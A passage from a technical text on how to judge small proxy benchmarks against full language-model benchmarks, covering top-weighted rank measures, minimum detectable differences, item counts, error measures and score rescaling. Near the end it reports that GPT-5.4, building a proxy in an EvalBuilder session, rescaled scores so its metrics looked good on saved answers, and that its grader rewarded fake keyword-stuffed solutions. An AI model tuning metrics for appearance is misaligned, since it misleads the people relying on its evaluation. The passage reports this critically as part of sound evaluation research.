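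Their alternative is AP correlation, named after average precision, a common measure of search quality. It goes down the proxy ranking and asks, for each model below the first, what share of the models above it really belong above it:

AP correlation = [2 / (N − 1)] × Σ c(i)/(i − 1) − 1

Here N is the number of models, the sum runs from place 2 to place N, and c(i) is the number of models above place i that also rank above the model at place i on the reference. Dividing c(i) by i − 1 gives the share of the models above place i that belong there. A mistake in first place can affect every share, while one near the bottom affects only the last few. For the order 4, 3, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8, the shares are 0, 0, 1/3, 1, 1, 1 and 1. They average 0.62, so the AP correlation is 2 × 0.62 − 1 = 0.24. If errors are spread evenly over the ranking, AP correlation equals tau on average, so a value well below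 tau suggests that the errors are concentrated at the top. Swapping the proxy and the reference can change the result.

Rank-biased overlap, which Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010) introduced in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, compares the top of the two lists at every depth. If A(d) is the share of models that the two top-d lists have in common, then

RBO = (1 − p) × [A(1) + p·A(2) + p²·A(3) + …]

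Whoever uses the measure has to choose the parameter p, which lies between 0 and 1. A small p puts nearly all the weight on the first few places. *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020) sets p so that the top 10% of systems carry 75% of the weight, which for 20 models means a p of about 0.68.

The table applies these measures to the example from Yilmaz and colleagues and adds a completely reversed ranking.

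| Proxy order | tau | AP correlation | RBO, p = 0.9 | RBO, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 3 1 2 5 6 7 8 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 1 2 3 4 8 7 5 6 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 8 7 6 5 4 3 2 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.59 | 0.33 |

Both alternatives give a higher score to the proxy that gets the top half right. But with rank-biased overlap, a completely wrong ranking still scores 0.59 out of 1 when p is 0.9, because both lists contain the same eight models and must overlap completely from the eighth place on. The measure is more useful for lists that are cut off or only partly share their members, such as the top tens of two leaderboards. Corsi and Urbano provide versions of rank-biased overlap for tied models, and *The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation* (2017) does the same for AP correlation. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014) offers a top-weighted tau designed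 to handle ties.

Top-weighting matters in practice because tau can be high even when two rankings disagree about the best system. Using data from TREC 7, Yilmaz and colleagues examined an evaluation that used only the relevance judgments for documents found by a single system. Its ranking had a tau of 0.954 with the full evaluation's ranking, but the system it ranked first was 11th in the full evaluation. When they left out the systems that relied on human help, tau hardly changed (0.956), while AP correlation, which is top-weighted, rose from 0.864 to 0.939.

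### How much does the proxy's choice cost?

Even top-weighted coefficients can mislead someone who wants to pick one model. Suppose a proxy ranks the worst of 50 models first, so its users would deploy that model, but puts the other 49 in the correct order. It reverses only 49 of 1,225 pairs, so tau is 0.92, and AP correlation is still 0.82.

Two direct measures avoid this. One is simply whether the same model comes first on both evaluations. The other is the number of reference points lost by choosing the proxy's winner:

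loss = reference score of the best model − reference score of the proxy's winner

In the six-model example, the proxy ranks C first. C scores 75 and A scores 82, so the loss is 7 points. Picking a model at random would lose 17 points on average. In the example with the four strong models, the proxy also ranks the wrong model first, but the loss is only 1 point, which may not matter. If several models tie for first on the proxy, we can average their losses.

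The loss depends on a single choice, so it can change abruptly when one model joins or leaves the comparison. Averaging over many possible choices gives a steadier measure. A user who relies on the proxy to choose between two of the six models would choose the wrong one in three of the 15 pairs, losing 7 points (A–C), 3 points (B–C) and 14 points (E–F). The average loss over all 15 pairs is 24/15, or 1.6 points. Pairwise accuracy counts these three errors equally, although the E–F error loses almost five times as many points as the B–C error.

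The measure should match the conclusion that the proxy has to preserve.

| Conclusion | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Which of two models is better | Pairwise accuracy, with ties reported separately |
| The order of a whole leaderboard | tau-a, or rho if large displacements are especially harmful |
| The order of the leading models | AP correlation, or rank-biased overlap for lists that are cut off |
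| Which model to deploy | Loss from choosing the proxy's winner |
| Whether scores rise together in a straight line | Pearson, with and without outliers |

### Why "tau above 0.9" has no general meaning

Many papers treat a tau of 0.9 as proof that two rankings are practically the same. Yilmaz and colleagues trace this convention to a 2001 paper by Ellen Voorhees on search evaluation, and it is now also used in evaluating language models. Wang and colleagues, for example, require a tau of 0.9 when choosing the size of a subset.

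The threshold is stricter when there are fewer models. With five models there are ten pairs, and a single reversal lowers tau to 0.8, so only a perfect ranking passes. With 17 models, a proxy can reverse six of the 136 pairs and still pass, which is enough to put the seventh-best model first. With more than 40 models, as in the example above, it can pass even if it puts the worst model first.

Tau also depends on which models are being ranked. *Problems with Kendall's Tau* (Sanderson and Soboroff, 2007) warned that decisions based on tau thresholds are less reliable than researchers had assumed. According to *What Does Affect the Correlation Among Evaluation Measures?* (Ferro, 2017), Sanderson and Soboroff observed that tau is higher when the systems' scores cover a wide range. Wang and colleagues deliberately included both similar models and models with large gaps between them. In their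 tests, random subsets of 100 questions already had an average tau of 0.86 to 0.91 on four benchmarks, so a more elaborate method that reaches 0.9 may have added very little.

Noise also limits how closely two rankings can agree. If two equally good tests each order every pair correctly 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of pairs, so the expected tau is 0.81. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for machine learning on tables that contain text, derives the expected tau between two independent benchmarks of the same size and finds that it depends on the noise and on the gaps between the models. *BenchBrowser* (2026) estimates a separate ceiling on agreement for each task by checking how well small random samples of the original test reproduce its ranking.

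Other papers use different thresholds. *RehearsalBench* required a rho of at least 0.6 and set that threshold before running the benchmark, so it couldn't be adjusted to fit the result. That is good practice, but it doesn't make 0.6 the right threshold for other teams. A team that picks one model from a shortlist could instead decide beforehand how many points on the reference evaluation it is willing to lose, then measure the loss on models whose scores are as close together as those on its list.

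## How close can two models be before the proxy stops telling them apart?

Models on a shortlist usually have similar scores, and a small proxy is most likely to rank similar models in the wrong order. Rank correlations and overall pairwise accuracy hide this problem because they mix close pairs with distant ones. Yauney and colleagues therefore calculate agreement separately for each size of accuracy gap and report the smallest gap at which the proxy is reliable, which is called the minimum detectable accuracy difference (MDAD).

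### How to calculate the MDAD

The MDAD calculation uses every pair of models that played no part in building the proxy. It groups the pairs into bands by the gap between their reference scores, then finds the share of pairs in each band that the proxy puts in the same order as the reference. The MDAD is the midpoint of the lowest band in which this share reaches 80%.

| Gap on the reference | Pairs | Same order on the proxy | Agreement |
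|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 point | 200 | 116 | 58% |
| about 2 points | 180 | 121 | 67% |
| about 3 points | 150 | 110 | 73% |
| about 4 points | 140 | 114 | 81% |
| about 5 points | 120 | 104 | 87% |

The MDAD is 4 points. The proxy still has some value below that, since it correctly orders two-thirds of the pairs that are 2 points apart.

Yauney and colleagues use bands half a point wide and count a tie on the proxy as an error. The 80% threshold is a convention from statistical power analysis, which estimates how often an experiment will detect a real difference.

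The MDAD tends to be too low when there is little data. It is the lowest band in which agreement exceeds 80%, and a band with few pairs can exceed 80% by luck. This probably explains why some estimates rose as Yauney and colleagues added trials. For 50 MMLU-Pro items chosen by Anchor Points, the MDAD rose from 2.9 points after 10 trials to 4.1 after 50, where it levelled off.

### Subsets of 10 to 1,000 items

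Yauney and colleagues used public results for MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, the reasoning tasks of BIG-bench Hard, and the graduate-level science questions of GPQA. They had results from 366 models for MMLU and drew on a pool of 470 models for the other benchmarks. In each of 50 trials, they randomly chose 300 source models and 50 held-out models, split the benchmark in half, and built subsets of 10 to 1,000 items from one half (up to 200 for GPQA). They used accuracy on that entire half as the reference. They compared Anchor Points, the item response method of *tinyBenchmarks*, two kinds of random sampling, and two methods that select across different kinds of items.

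With 10 items, no method could reliably order models less than 3 points apart on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro, 6 on BIG-bench Hard or 6.5 on GPQA. Anchor Points did far better than the other methods at this size. On MMLU, the MDAD was 12.5 points for *tinyBenchmarks* and 20 for random sampling.

The advantage over random sampling shrank as the subsets grew. Random sampling was competitive from about 250 items on the three larger benchmarks and at 200 items on GPQA. But half of GPQA has only 224 items, so every method had to pick nearly all of them.

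At 1,000 items, Anchor Points had the highest MDAD of any method. Yauney and colleagues suspect the cause is its weights, which depend on how many items each anchor represents. On MMLU-Pro, 47% of the anchors represented only themselves, while the largest 10% of clusters contained half of all items, so 100 anchors carried half the weight. If the anchors were random items, such uneven weights would make 1,000 of them no more precise than about 360 equally weighted ones.

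What an MDAD means in practice depends on the models being compared. Yauney and colleagues looked at 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 items, every method had an MDAD of at least 5 points, and 51% of the pairs of models were no more than 5 points apart. The paper describes these comparisons as "not likely to be preserved", which is a little too strong. If the gaps were spread evenly between 0 and 5 points and the MDAD were exactly 5, the proxy would still order about two-thirds of these pairs correctly, but users wouldn't know which ones. Even with 1,000 items, most methods had an MDAD of 2 points, and 21% of the pairs were no more than 2 points apart.

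Comparing a small model with a large one is much easier than comparing two models of similar size. Among models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, about a third of pairs were less than 5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, and the share was about the same among models with 68 to 72 billion. Only 7% of pairs with one model from each group were that close.

Two proxies can also have the same MDAD but very different rank correlations. With 10 items chosen by Anchor Points, the MDAD was about 6 points on both BIG-bench Hard and GPQA, but Kendall's tau was 0.73 on BIG-bench Hard and 0.43 on GPQA. The range of scores probably explains much of the difference in tau. Models scored between 25% and 75% on BIG-bench Hard but only between 21% and 45% on GPQA, so a larger share of the GPQA pairs were too close for the proxy to separate.

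All four benchmarks consist of questions with fixed answers, and the largest model had 141 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to agent benchmarks or to today's strongest models. For random subsets, however, we can calculate the MDAD for other benchmarks.

### Why a random subset needs hundreds of items

Let δ be the gap between models A and B on the reference, and let d be the share of items on which exactly one of them succeeds. If A is the better model, A alone succeeds on a share (d + δ)/2 of the items, and B alone on (d − δ)/2. The other items don't affect the gap, because both models get the same score on them.

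For a randomly drawn item, A's score minus B's score is therefore +1, −1 or 0. Its mean is δ and its variance is d − δ². Over n items, the average difference still has mean δ, with a standard deviation of √((d − δ²)/n). Unless n is very small, this average roughly follows a normal distribution, so

chance of the correct order ≈ Φ(δ√n / √(d − δ²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

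Suppose the models are 2 points apart and disagree on 30% of the items. With 100 items, the expression in brackets is 0.02 × 10 / √0.2996 = 0.365, which gives a 64% chance of the correct order. To reach 80%, the expression must equal 0.84, so

n ≈ 0.71 × (d − δ²) / δ²

which is about 530 items. The table gives the number of items for other cases.

| Gap on the reference | d = 0.10 | d = 0.20 | d = 0.30 |
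|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 710 | 1,420 | 2,120 |
| 2 points | 180 | 350 | 530 |
| 5 points | 28 | 56 | 84 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of items. Raising the threshold from 80% to 95% multiplies it by 3.8.

The formula counts a tie as half right, but Yauney and colleagues count it as an error. Subtracting half an item from A's expected lead adjusts for this. With d = 0.30, the formula comes fairly close to the MDADs they measured for random subsets, with or without this adjustment.

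| Benchmark | Items | Formula, ties half right | Formula, ties as errors | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 10 | 14 | 19 | 20 |
| MMLU-Pro | 50 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 100 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| MMLU | 801 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

Ties matter most with 10 items because they are common at that size. The measured values for MMLU-Pro are slightly below both versions, which suggests the models disagreed on somewhat less than 30% of its items.

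The calculation assumes that the reference is much larger than the subset. If the reference has only N items, the subset already contains a good part of it, and fewer items are enough:

1/n = 1/n₀ + 1/N

where n₀ is the number from the earlier formula. For a 2-point gap and d = 0.30, this gives about 257 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, or 76 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench. A random subset that has to separate such close models would save about half the cost of SWE-bench Verified but very little of the cost of Terminal-Bench.

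### How often do two models disagree?

The number of items depends heavily on d. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that the variance of the difference between two models' scores on an item is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is their accuracy. For models with similar scores, this variance is almost equal to d, so d ≈ 0.25 at 50% accuracy, 0.21 at 70% and 0.09 at 90%. Our value of 0.30 is therefore somewhat cautious.

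Individual pairs can differ greatly from this rule. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) examined the top ten MMLU-Pro models on a public leaderboard. From the published figures, we can calculate that the first and second models disagreed on about 3% of the questions and the fifth and sixth on about 26%. Although the first pair was closer in score (1.18 points apart, against 1.88), a random subset would need only about 150 questions to order it correctly 80% of the time, against about 520 for the second pair. A single MDAD averages over such differences, so a team comparing models that rarely disagree, as two versions of one model might, may need far fewer items than it suggests.

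*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that how precisely a benchmark can compare two models on the same items depends on how often they disagree, regardless of the benchmark's difficulty. Treating the two runs as independent samples ignores this and overestimates the number of items an evaluation needs. On 40 pairs of results, Kotawala found that the paired calculation, which accounts for disagreement, typically required less than half as many items as the independent one.

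Part of d comes from randomness in the models' answers. Two identical models that each solve every item half the time would disagree on half the items. Averaging several answers per item reduces this part. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must score 8 points apart for the difference to be significant with one answer per problem, but only 2 to 4 points apart with averaging.

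New items are usually a better use of the same money, though. With n items and K answers to each, the variance of the difference is

(variance between items)/n + (variance between answers)/(nK)

The first term falls only when n rises, while the second depends only on the total number of answers, nK. If each answer costs the same, collecting repeated answers therefore makes sense mainly when no more suitable items are available.

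### The correct order is easier to get than a significant difference

The MDAD asks only whether the better model comes out ahead. A significance test asks for more, because the lead must be too large to explain by chance. To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, we need

n ≈ 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

which is about 11 times as many items. For the pair with a 2-point gap and d = 0.30, the number rises from 530 to about 5,900. For two models exactly one MDAD apart, a random subset would show a significant difference only about 13% of the time.

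*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) introduced this kind of analysis to language research and inspired the MDAD. In one of its examples, with 500 items and a true gap of 2 points, the chance of a significant result was only about 25%. By the formulas above, the better model would still score higher about 90% of the time. But the experiments that reached significance would show an average gap of nearly 4 points instead of 2, so a team that reports only its significant results will overestimate its improvements.

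Full benchmarks can fail this stricter test too. Kotawala compared five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, pair by pair, on four benchmarks. A comparison counted as unresolved if the benchmark had too few items for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the observed size.

| Observed gap | Comparisons | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1 point | 3 | 3 |
| 1 to 2 points | 4 | 4 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 |
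| more than 5 points | 23 | 0 |

Among the ten best models on MMLU-Pro, even 12,032 questions were too few to tell which model was better in four of the nine pairs with adjacent ranks. A proxy that reverses the reference's order for such a pair may be right about which model is better.

Kotawala also found an easy mistake in these calculations. Some calculators give the number of items per model for two independent samples. Multiplying that number by 1 minus the correlation between the models' answers gives about half the items needed. For models with 65% and 60% accuracy and a correlation of 0.3, the correct number was 1,028, but this shortcut gave 515 with three of five common formulas and tools.

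A few benchmarks now publish the smallest score gap they can resolve. *PolyRoute* (2026), a test with 322 items, reports that its five best fine-tuned systems disagree on an average of 3.6% of the items. At a 1% significance level, the smallest gap it can resolve is 3.6 points, but the largest gap among these systems is 2.8. The test has only about 26 items per language, so it doesn't rank systems by language.

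### Noise also spreads scores

EvalBuilder's spread ratio, which divides the standard deviation of the proxy scores by that of the reference scores, has no such safeguard. A value of 1 is supposed to be ideal, but chance also spreads the proxy scores. If equally good models disagree on a share d of n tasks, their scores will have a standard deviation of about √(d/(2n)). With 50 tasks and d = 0.30, that is 5.5 points. If the reference scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, the spread ratio will be about 1.4 even if the proxy detects no real differences.

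The variances of real differences and noise add, so a fair random subset of 50 items from the reference would have a standard deviation of about √(4² + 5.5²) = 6.8 points, which gives a ratio of 1.7. A ratio of 1 is therefore the wrong target for a small proxy. With 200 items, the noise is 2.7 points, so a proxy with a ratio of exactly 1 would have real differences of only √(4² − 2.7²) = 2.9 points, about three-quarters of those on the reference.

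A simple way to correct the measure is to estimate the noise by resampling the tasks, subtract its square from the square of the observed standard deviation, and take the square root. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the proxy shows no more separation than chance would produce. The corrected ratio still doesn't show whether the differences are in the right direction.

### Measures that compare differences with noise

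Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, proposed three measures that account for uncertainty. They had built Arena-Hard-Auto as a cheap proxy for Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better. Arena-Hard-Auto uses a language model to judge answers to 500 difficult user requests.

Separability with confidence is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Agreement with confidence also uses the reference evaluation, and gives a pair 1 if both evaluations separate the models and agree on the order, −1 if both separate them but disagree, and 0 if either can't separate them. The pair rank Brier score is the average, over all pairs, of the squared difference between 1 and the proxy's estimated probability that the better model is ahead. A pair contributes 0.01 if that probability is 90% and 0.16 if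 it is 60%. If the proxy assigns 90% or 60% to the worse model instead, the pair contributes 0.81 or 0.36. Lower scores are better, and always giving 50% leads to a score of 0.25.

They compared three benchmarks on 20 leading models of the time, with Chatbot Arena as the reference.

| | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.932 | 0.919 | 0.899 |
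| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Agreement with confidence | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Pair rank Brier score | 0.069 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The benchmarks have almost the same rank correlations, but MT-Bench separates only about a quarter as many pairs of models as the others. A developer choosing between two similar models would learn much less from it than its correlation suggests.

However, two of the agreement figures don't fit the definition. A pair can score 1 only if both evaluations separate the models, and Chatbot Arena separated 85.8% of the pairs. The average over all pairs therefore can't exceed 85.8%, but the paper reports 90.9% for Arena-Hard-Auto. MT-Bench's agreement figure is also higher than the share of pairs it separated. Li and colleagues may have left some unseparated pairs out of the average.

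Separability, like the spread of scores, can't reveal a wrong order. It is also stricter than an ordinary significance test. If two scores are independent and equally precise, their intervals stop overlapping only when the gap is 3.9 standard errors of a single score, but a gap of 2.8 is enough for significance. If the models answer the same items, an even smaller gap may be significant.

Heineman and colleagues combine separation and noise in a signal-to-noise ratio, designed for developers who use small models to predict which training data will work best for large ones:

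signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score

noise = standard deviation of a model's scores over its last training checkpoints / mean score

The ratio of signal to noise accounted for about 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how often the small models ordered the datasets correctly. Neither signal nor noise alone was a good predictor.

This ratio can also help choose items. Heineman and colleagues ranked MMLU's subjects by signal-to-noise ratio and kept the highest-ranked ones. With only 16 subjects, the ratio was higher than for the full test, and the small models' decisions were correct 2.6 percentage points more often. Some of the lowest-ranked subjects had faulty answer keys. Of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, 10 were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

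Using a finer scoring rule can have a larger effect than choosing different items. When Heineman and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong scores with the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer, the signal-to-noise ratio for a set of mathematics problems rose from 1.9 to 88.6. Small models' scores then predicted the better dataset 90% of the time instead of 51%. Small models solve few of these problems, so their accuracy is a poor guide to which one is improving. But this approach requires access to the models' probabilities, and it changes what the benchmark measures.

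The signal in this ratio depends only on the best and worst models, so a single very weak model can raise it sharply. The noise reflects variation from training but leaves out variation from the choice of proxy items. For finished models and a small set of tasks, it is more useful to divide the difference between two models by its standard error, √((d − δ²)/n).

### Items that every model solves

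A benchmark stops separating models when they all get nearly the same score, which researchers call saturation. Several leading models have scored above 90% on MMLU. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report MMLU results, though they may have reasons other than saturation.

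Items that every model passes, or every model fails, add cost without helping to tell the models apart. If they make up half of a benchmark, removing them doubles both the gap δ and the disagreement rate d. In the example with a 2-point gap and d = 0.30, the gap rises to 4 points and d to 0.60, while the number of items falls from 530 to 265. Removing the items changes the models' scores but not their order. To recover the old scores, we would have to add the removed items back as passes or failures.

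An item that does not separate some models may still separate others. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined items that the strongest models in its reference group had solved. Every model tested solved 140 of 200 such items in science and 102 in mathematics. The remaining items could still separate weaker models. Items that no model can solve may separate models once stronger ones arrive, so a team that plans to test future models has reason to keep some of them.

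Some definitions of saturation are based only on the spread of scores, not the number of items. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) counts a benchmark as saturated if the gap between the best and the median model is less than 5% of the possible range. But with d = 0.15, a 1-point gap on 10,000 items would give the correct order more than 99% of the time, while a 5-point gap on 50 items would do so only about 82% of the time.

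Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, compare the gap with its uncertainty instead. They divide the difference between the best and the fifth-best score by its standard error, call the result R, and calculate

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The saturation index is close to 1 when the top five models are too close to separate. This differs from stagnation, in which the top models are just as close together but far from the highest possible score. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the paper calls high or very high saturation. Larger benchmarks tended to be less saturated. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private.

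These numbers depend heavily on one assumption. To limit the influence of a few very large benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of items with its square root, so a 500-item benchmark counts as having about 22. If its best model scores 78% and its fifth-best 74%, the index is 0.91, or "very high" saturation. With the actual number of items, it would be 0.11, or "low". When Akhtar and colleagues used the actual number for all 60 benchmarks, the order hardly changed (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a benchmark can still separate two particular models. For that decision, the gap, the disagreement rate and the actual number of items are enough.

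## Do the proxy's scores match the reference's scores?

Score values matter, as well as order, when we apply an acceptance threshold or compare a model with published scores. If a proxy's scores are 5 points too low, a model that scores 72% on the proxy would score 77% on the full benchmark. It is better than a rival with a published score of 75%, but it appears to be worse. A constant error doesn't affect measured progress over time, because it cancels out when we subtract an old score from a new one. But if the proxy halves the differences between models, a 10-point improvement will look like 5 points.

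### Three measures of error

Let p(m) be model m's score on the proxy and r(m) its score on the reference. For K models, the mean absolute error (MAE), the bias and the root mean squared error (RMSE) are

MAE = Σ|p(m) − r(m)| / K

bias = Σ[p(m) − r(m)] / K

RMSE = √(Σ[p(m) − r(m)]² / K)

The RMSE gives extra weight to large errors, so it is never smaller than the MAE.

Comparing the MAE with the bias shows whether a proxy's errors all point in the same direction, because only then are the two the same size. In the results of Zhu and colleagues, this is true of four of the five proxies for Terminal-Bench. Three of them scored every model at or above its reference score, and the fourth scored every model at or below it.

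The six invented models from the comparison of rank measures can serve as an example here too.

| Model | Reference | Proxy | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 66 | −16 | 256 |
| B | 78 | 64 | −14 | 196 |
| C | 75 | 70 | −5 | 25 |
| D | 61 | 50 | −11 | 121 |
| E | 54 | 38 | −16 | 256 |
| F | 40 | 42 | +2 | 4 |
| Average | 65 | 55 | −10 | 143 |

The bias is −10 points, the MAE is 10.7 points, and the RMSE is √143, or 12.0 points.

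### Where the error comes from

The mean squared error, which is the square of the RMSE, splits exactly into three parts:

mean squared error = bias² + (σ_proxy − σ_reference)² + 2 × σ_proxy × σ_reference × (1 − correlation)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the models' scores (dividing by K), and the correlation is Pearson's. In the example, σ_proxy is 12.3, σ_reference is 14.8 and the correlation is 0.8996, so

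143 = 100 + 6.3 + 36.7

The proxy's squared error has three parts. The first is bias, which comes from scores that are too low overall. The second comes from a difference in spread between the proxy's scores and the reference's, and the third from models that the proxy misplaces relative to the others. Bias makes up about 70% of the squared error. Adding 10 points to every proxy score would remove it and reduce the RMSE from 12.0 to 6.6.

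The second part is harder to remove than it looks. If we also stretch the proxy scores until their standard deviation is 14.8, the second part disappears, but the third grows from 36.7 to 44.2 because stretching magnifies the misplacements as well. The total rises slightly, from 43.0 to 44.2. The best possible straight-line adjustment leaves a mean squared error of

σ_reference² × (1 − correlation²)

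which is 41.9 here, or an RMSE of 6.5 points. Only a proxy that correlates better with the reference can do better than that.

### A small error may be no better than guessing

We can compare any proxy's error with the error from guessing the average reference score for every model. In the example above, guessing 65 for every model gives an MAE of 13.3 points, so the proxy's 10.7 is a modest improvement. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proxy for SWE-bench Verified had an average error of only 3.0 points, but guessing the average would probably have done just as well.

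R² makes the same comparison with squared errors:

R² = 1 − mean squared error / σ_reference²

A negative R² means the proxy does worse than the constant guess. The example has an R² of 1 − 143/220 = 0.35, which rises to 0.80 once we remove the bias. If the reference scores were only a quarter as far apart and the proxy's errors stayed the same, the constant guess would have an MAE of 3.3 points, and R² would be about −9.

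A large bias can also hide how little a proxy's scores differ between models. GPT-5.4's proxy for Terminal-Bench overrated the models by 15.8 points on average, and its scores had only 6% of the reference's spread. Subtracting 15.8 points from each score would correct the average but leave almost the same score for every model.

The spread of scores also affects comparisons between benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that benchmarks on which models' scores vary widely are harder to predict, so a method can have a lower average error simply because it was tested on many benchmarks where models score similarly. When Bowyer and colleagues average errors over several benchmarks, they weight each benchmark by 1/σ_reference, so a 2-point error counts five times as much on a benchmark with a standard deviation of 4 points as on one with 20.

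In practice, the constant guess has to come from the source models, because nobody knows the new models' average in advance. Using the new models' own average sets a stricter standard, so a report should specify which average it uses.

### Averages hide large errors for single models

A proxy with zero bias can still give inaccurate scores. If its scores are off by +12, −12, +1 and −1 points for four models, its bias is 0 but its MAE is 6.5.

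The MAE can also hide large errors. A proxy that is off by 3 points for each of ten models has the same MAE as one that is off by 1 point for nine models and by 21 for the tenth.

| | Median error | MAE | RMSE | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten errors of 3 points | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Nine of 1 point, one of 21 | 1 | 3.0 | 6.7 | 21 |

The second proxy looks better than the first by the median, equal by MAE, and much worse by RMSE. For a decision about the tenth model, only the 21-point error on that model matters.

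Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted models' missing benchmark scores with a median error of 4.6 points. They report medians because a few errors were very large. The typical error differed about 40-fold between the easiest and hardest models to predict. Predictions were better for models that resembled others in the data and had more known scores. They used signs like these, along with the disagreement among several prediction methods, to estimate each prediction's reliability. The median error was 1.8 points among the 20% of predictions that looked most reliable.

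### Rescaling can hide the problem

A builder who knows the source models' reference scores can make the proxy's average and spread match theirs with a straight-line formula:

rescaled score = r̄ + (σ_reference / σ_proxy) × (p − p̄)

where r̄ and p̄ are the source models' average scores on the reference and the proxy. For these models, the bias is then exactly 0 and the spread ratio exactly 1, however poor the proxy is. The formula doesn't change the models' order or their correlation with the reference, so it adds no information about which model is better.

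The formula can also make other models' scores match the reference less closely. In this invented example, the proxy barely separates three source models, so the formula multiplies their differences by five.

| Model | Reference | Proxy | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| Source 2 | 50 | 72 | 50 |
| Source 3 | 60 | 74 | 60 |
| New 1 | 75 | 75 | 65 |
| New 2 | 80 | 73 | 55 |

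Rescaling reduces the source models' MAE from 22 points to 0, but it increases the new models' MAE from 3.5 points to 17.5. It also magnifies noise. If a second run changed a model's proxy score by 2 points, its rescaled score would change by 10.

In one EvalBuilder session, GPT-5.4 fitted such a formula to the source models' averages and standard deviations after the order of the models had stopped improving. On the saved answers, the error and bias shrank and the spread came close to the reference's. When Zhu and colleagues collected new answers from the same models, the error grew again and the scores ended up much closer together. The scoring program also gave high marks to fake solutions that contained the right keywords and a function that did nothing, which no rescaling could have corrected.

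Rescaling can even change the order of models if a scoring program applies it to each answer and cuts off the results at 0 and 1, as DeepSeek-V4-Flash's did. Suppose model A scores 0.90 and 0.30 on two tasks and model B scores 0.60 and 0.55, so A leads by an average of 0.600 to 0.575. If the program doubles each score and subtracts 0.5, A's scores become 1.00 (cut off from 1.30) and 0.10, and B's become 0.70 and 0.60. B now leads by an average of 0.65 to 0.55.

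Rescaling can still be valid if the relationship between the two scales is stable, because the formula will then work for new models too. But the formula is part of the proxy, so the builder has to finalize it before the test and judge it on models the builder didn't use to fit it.

### Regression pulls scores towards the average

Proxies based on regression tend to rate weak models too high and strong models too low, an effect statisticians call shrinkage. It occurs because an imperfect proxy score is partly luck. A model with a very high proxy score is probably good, but luck probably raised its score too, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is closer to the average than the proxy score suggests.

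If the relationship between the two scores is linear, a model with reference score r receives an average prediction of

r̄ + correlation² × (r − r̄)

Suppose the source models average 60% and the correlation is 0.8. A model that really scores 80% will get a prediction of 60 + 0.8² × 20 = 72.8% on average, and one that really scores 40% will get 47.2%. An improvement from 70% to 80% will look like 6.4 points. The penalty in ridge regression pulls predictions further toward the average.

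Shrinkage is acceptable if the aim is a small average error, because stretching the predictions back to the full range would increase the squared error, as it did in the six-model example. But shrinkage affects the best models most, and these are often the ones people want to evaluate. With a threshold of 75%, the model that really scores 80% would usually fail.

Bowyer and colleagues found this pattern on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They chose questions that were informative about a model's total score but overlapped little with each other, then used kernel ridge regression to predict the full score. For the source models, the RMSE was 0.6 points, compared with 4.0 for the plain average of a random sample. But when they plotted predicted scores against true scores, the points formed a slight S. The predictions were too high for the weakest models and too low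 for the strongest, while those for models in the middle varied less than other methods' predictions. The S was clearer on some other benchmarks.

The choice of questions probably contributes to the S-shape. The method favours questions of medium difficulty, and a very strong model may get all of them right. An even stronger model then can't get a higher predicted score, even if it would do better on the full benchmark. Bowyer and colleagues therefore advise against using their subsets for models much better or worse than the source models.

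Changing the scale can help when scores are near 0% or 100%. Zeng and Papailiopoulos convert each percentage s to log(s / (100 − s)) before predicting, then convert the result back. On this scale, the step from 90% to 95% is almost twice as large as the step from 50% to 60%, so differences between models near the top don't disappear. The conversion also keeps predictions between 0% and 100%, but it doesn't remove shrinkage.

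### What makes an estimate unbiased

The mean of a random sample is an unbiased estimate, so it doesn't have this tendency towards the middle. Its average over all the samples we could have drawn equals the true score. Suppose a model solves three of a benchmark's four items, so its score is 75%. There are six ways to pick two items. Three include the failed item and give 50%, and the other three give 100%, so the average is 75%.

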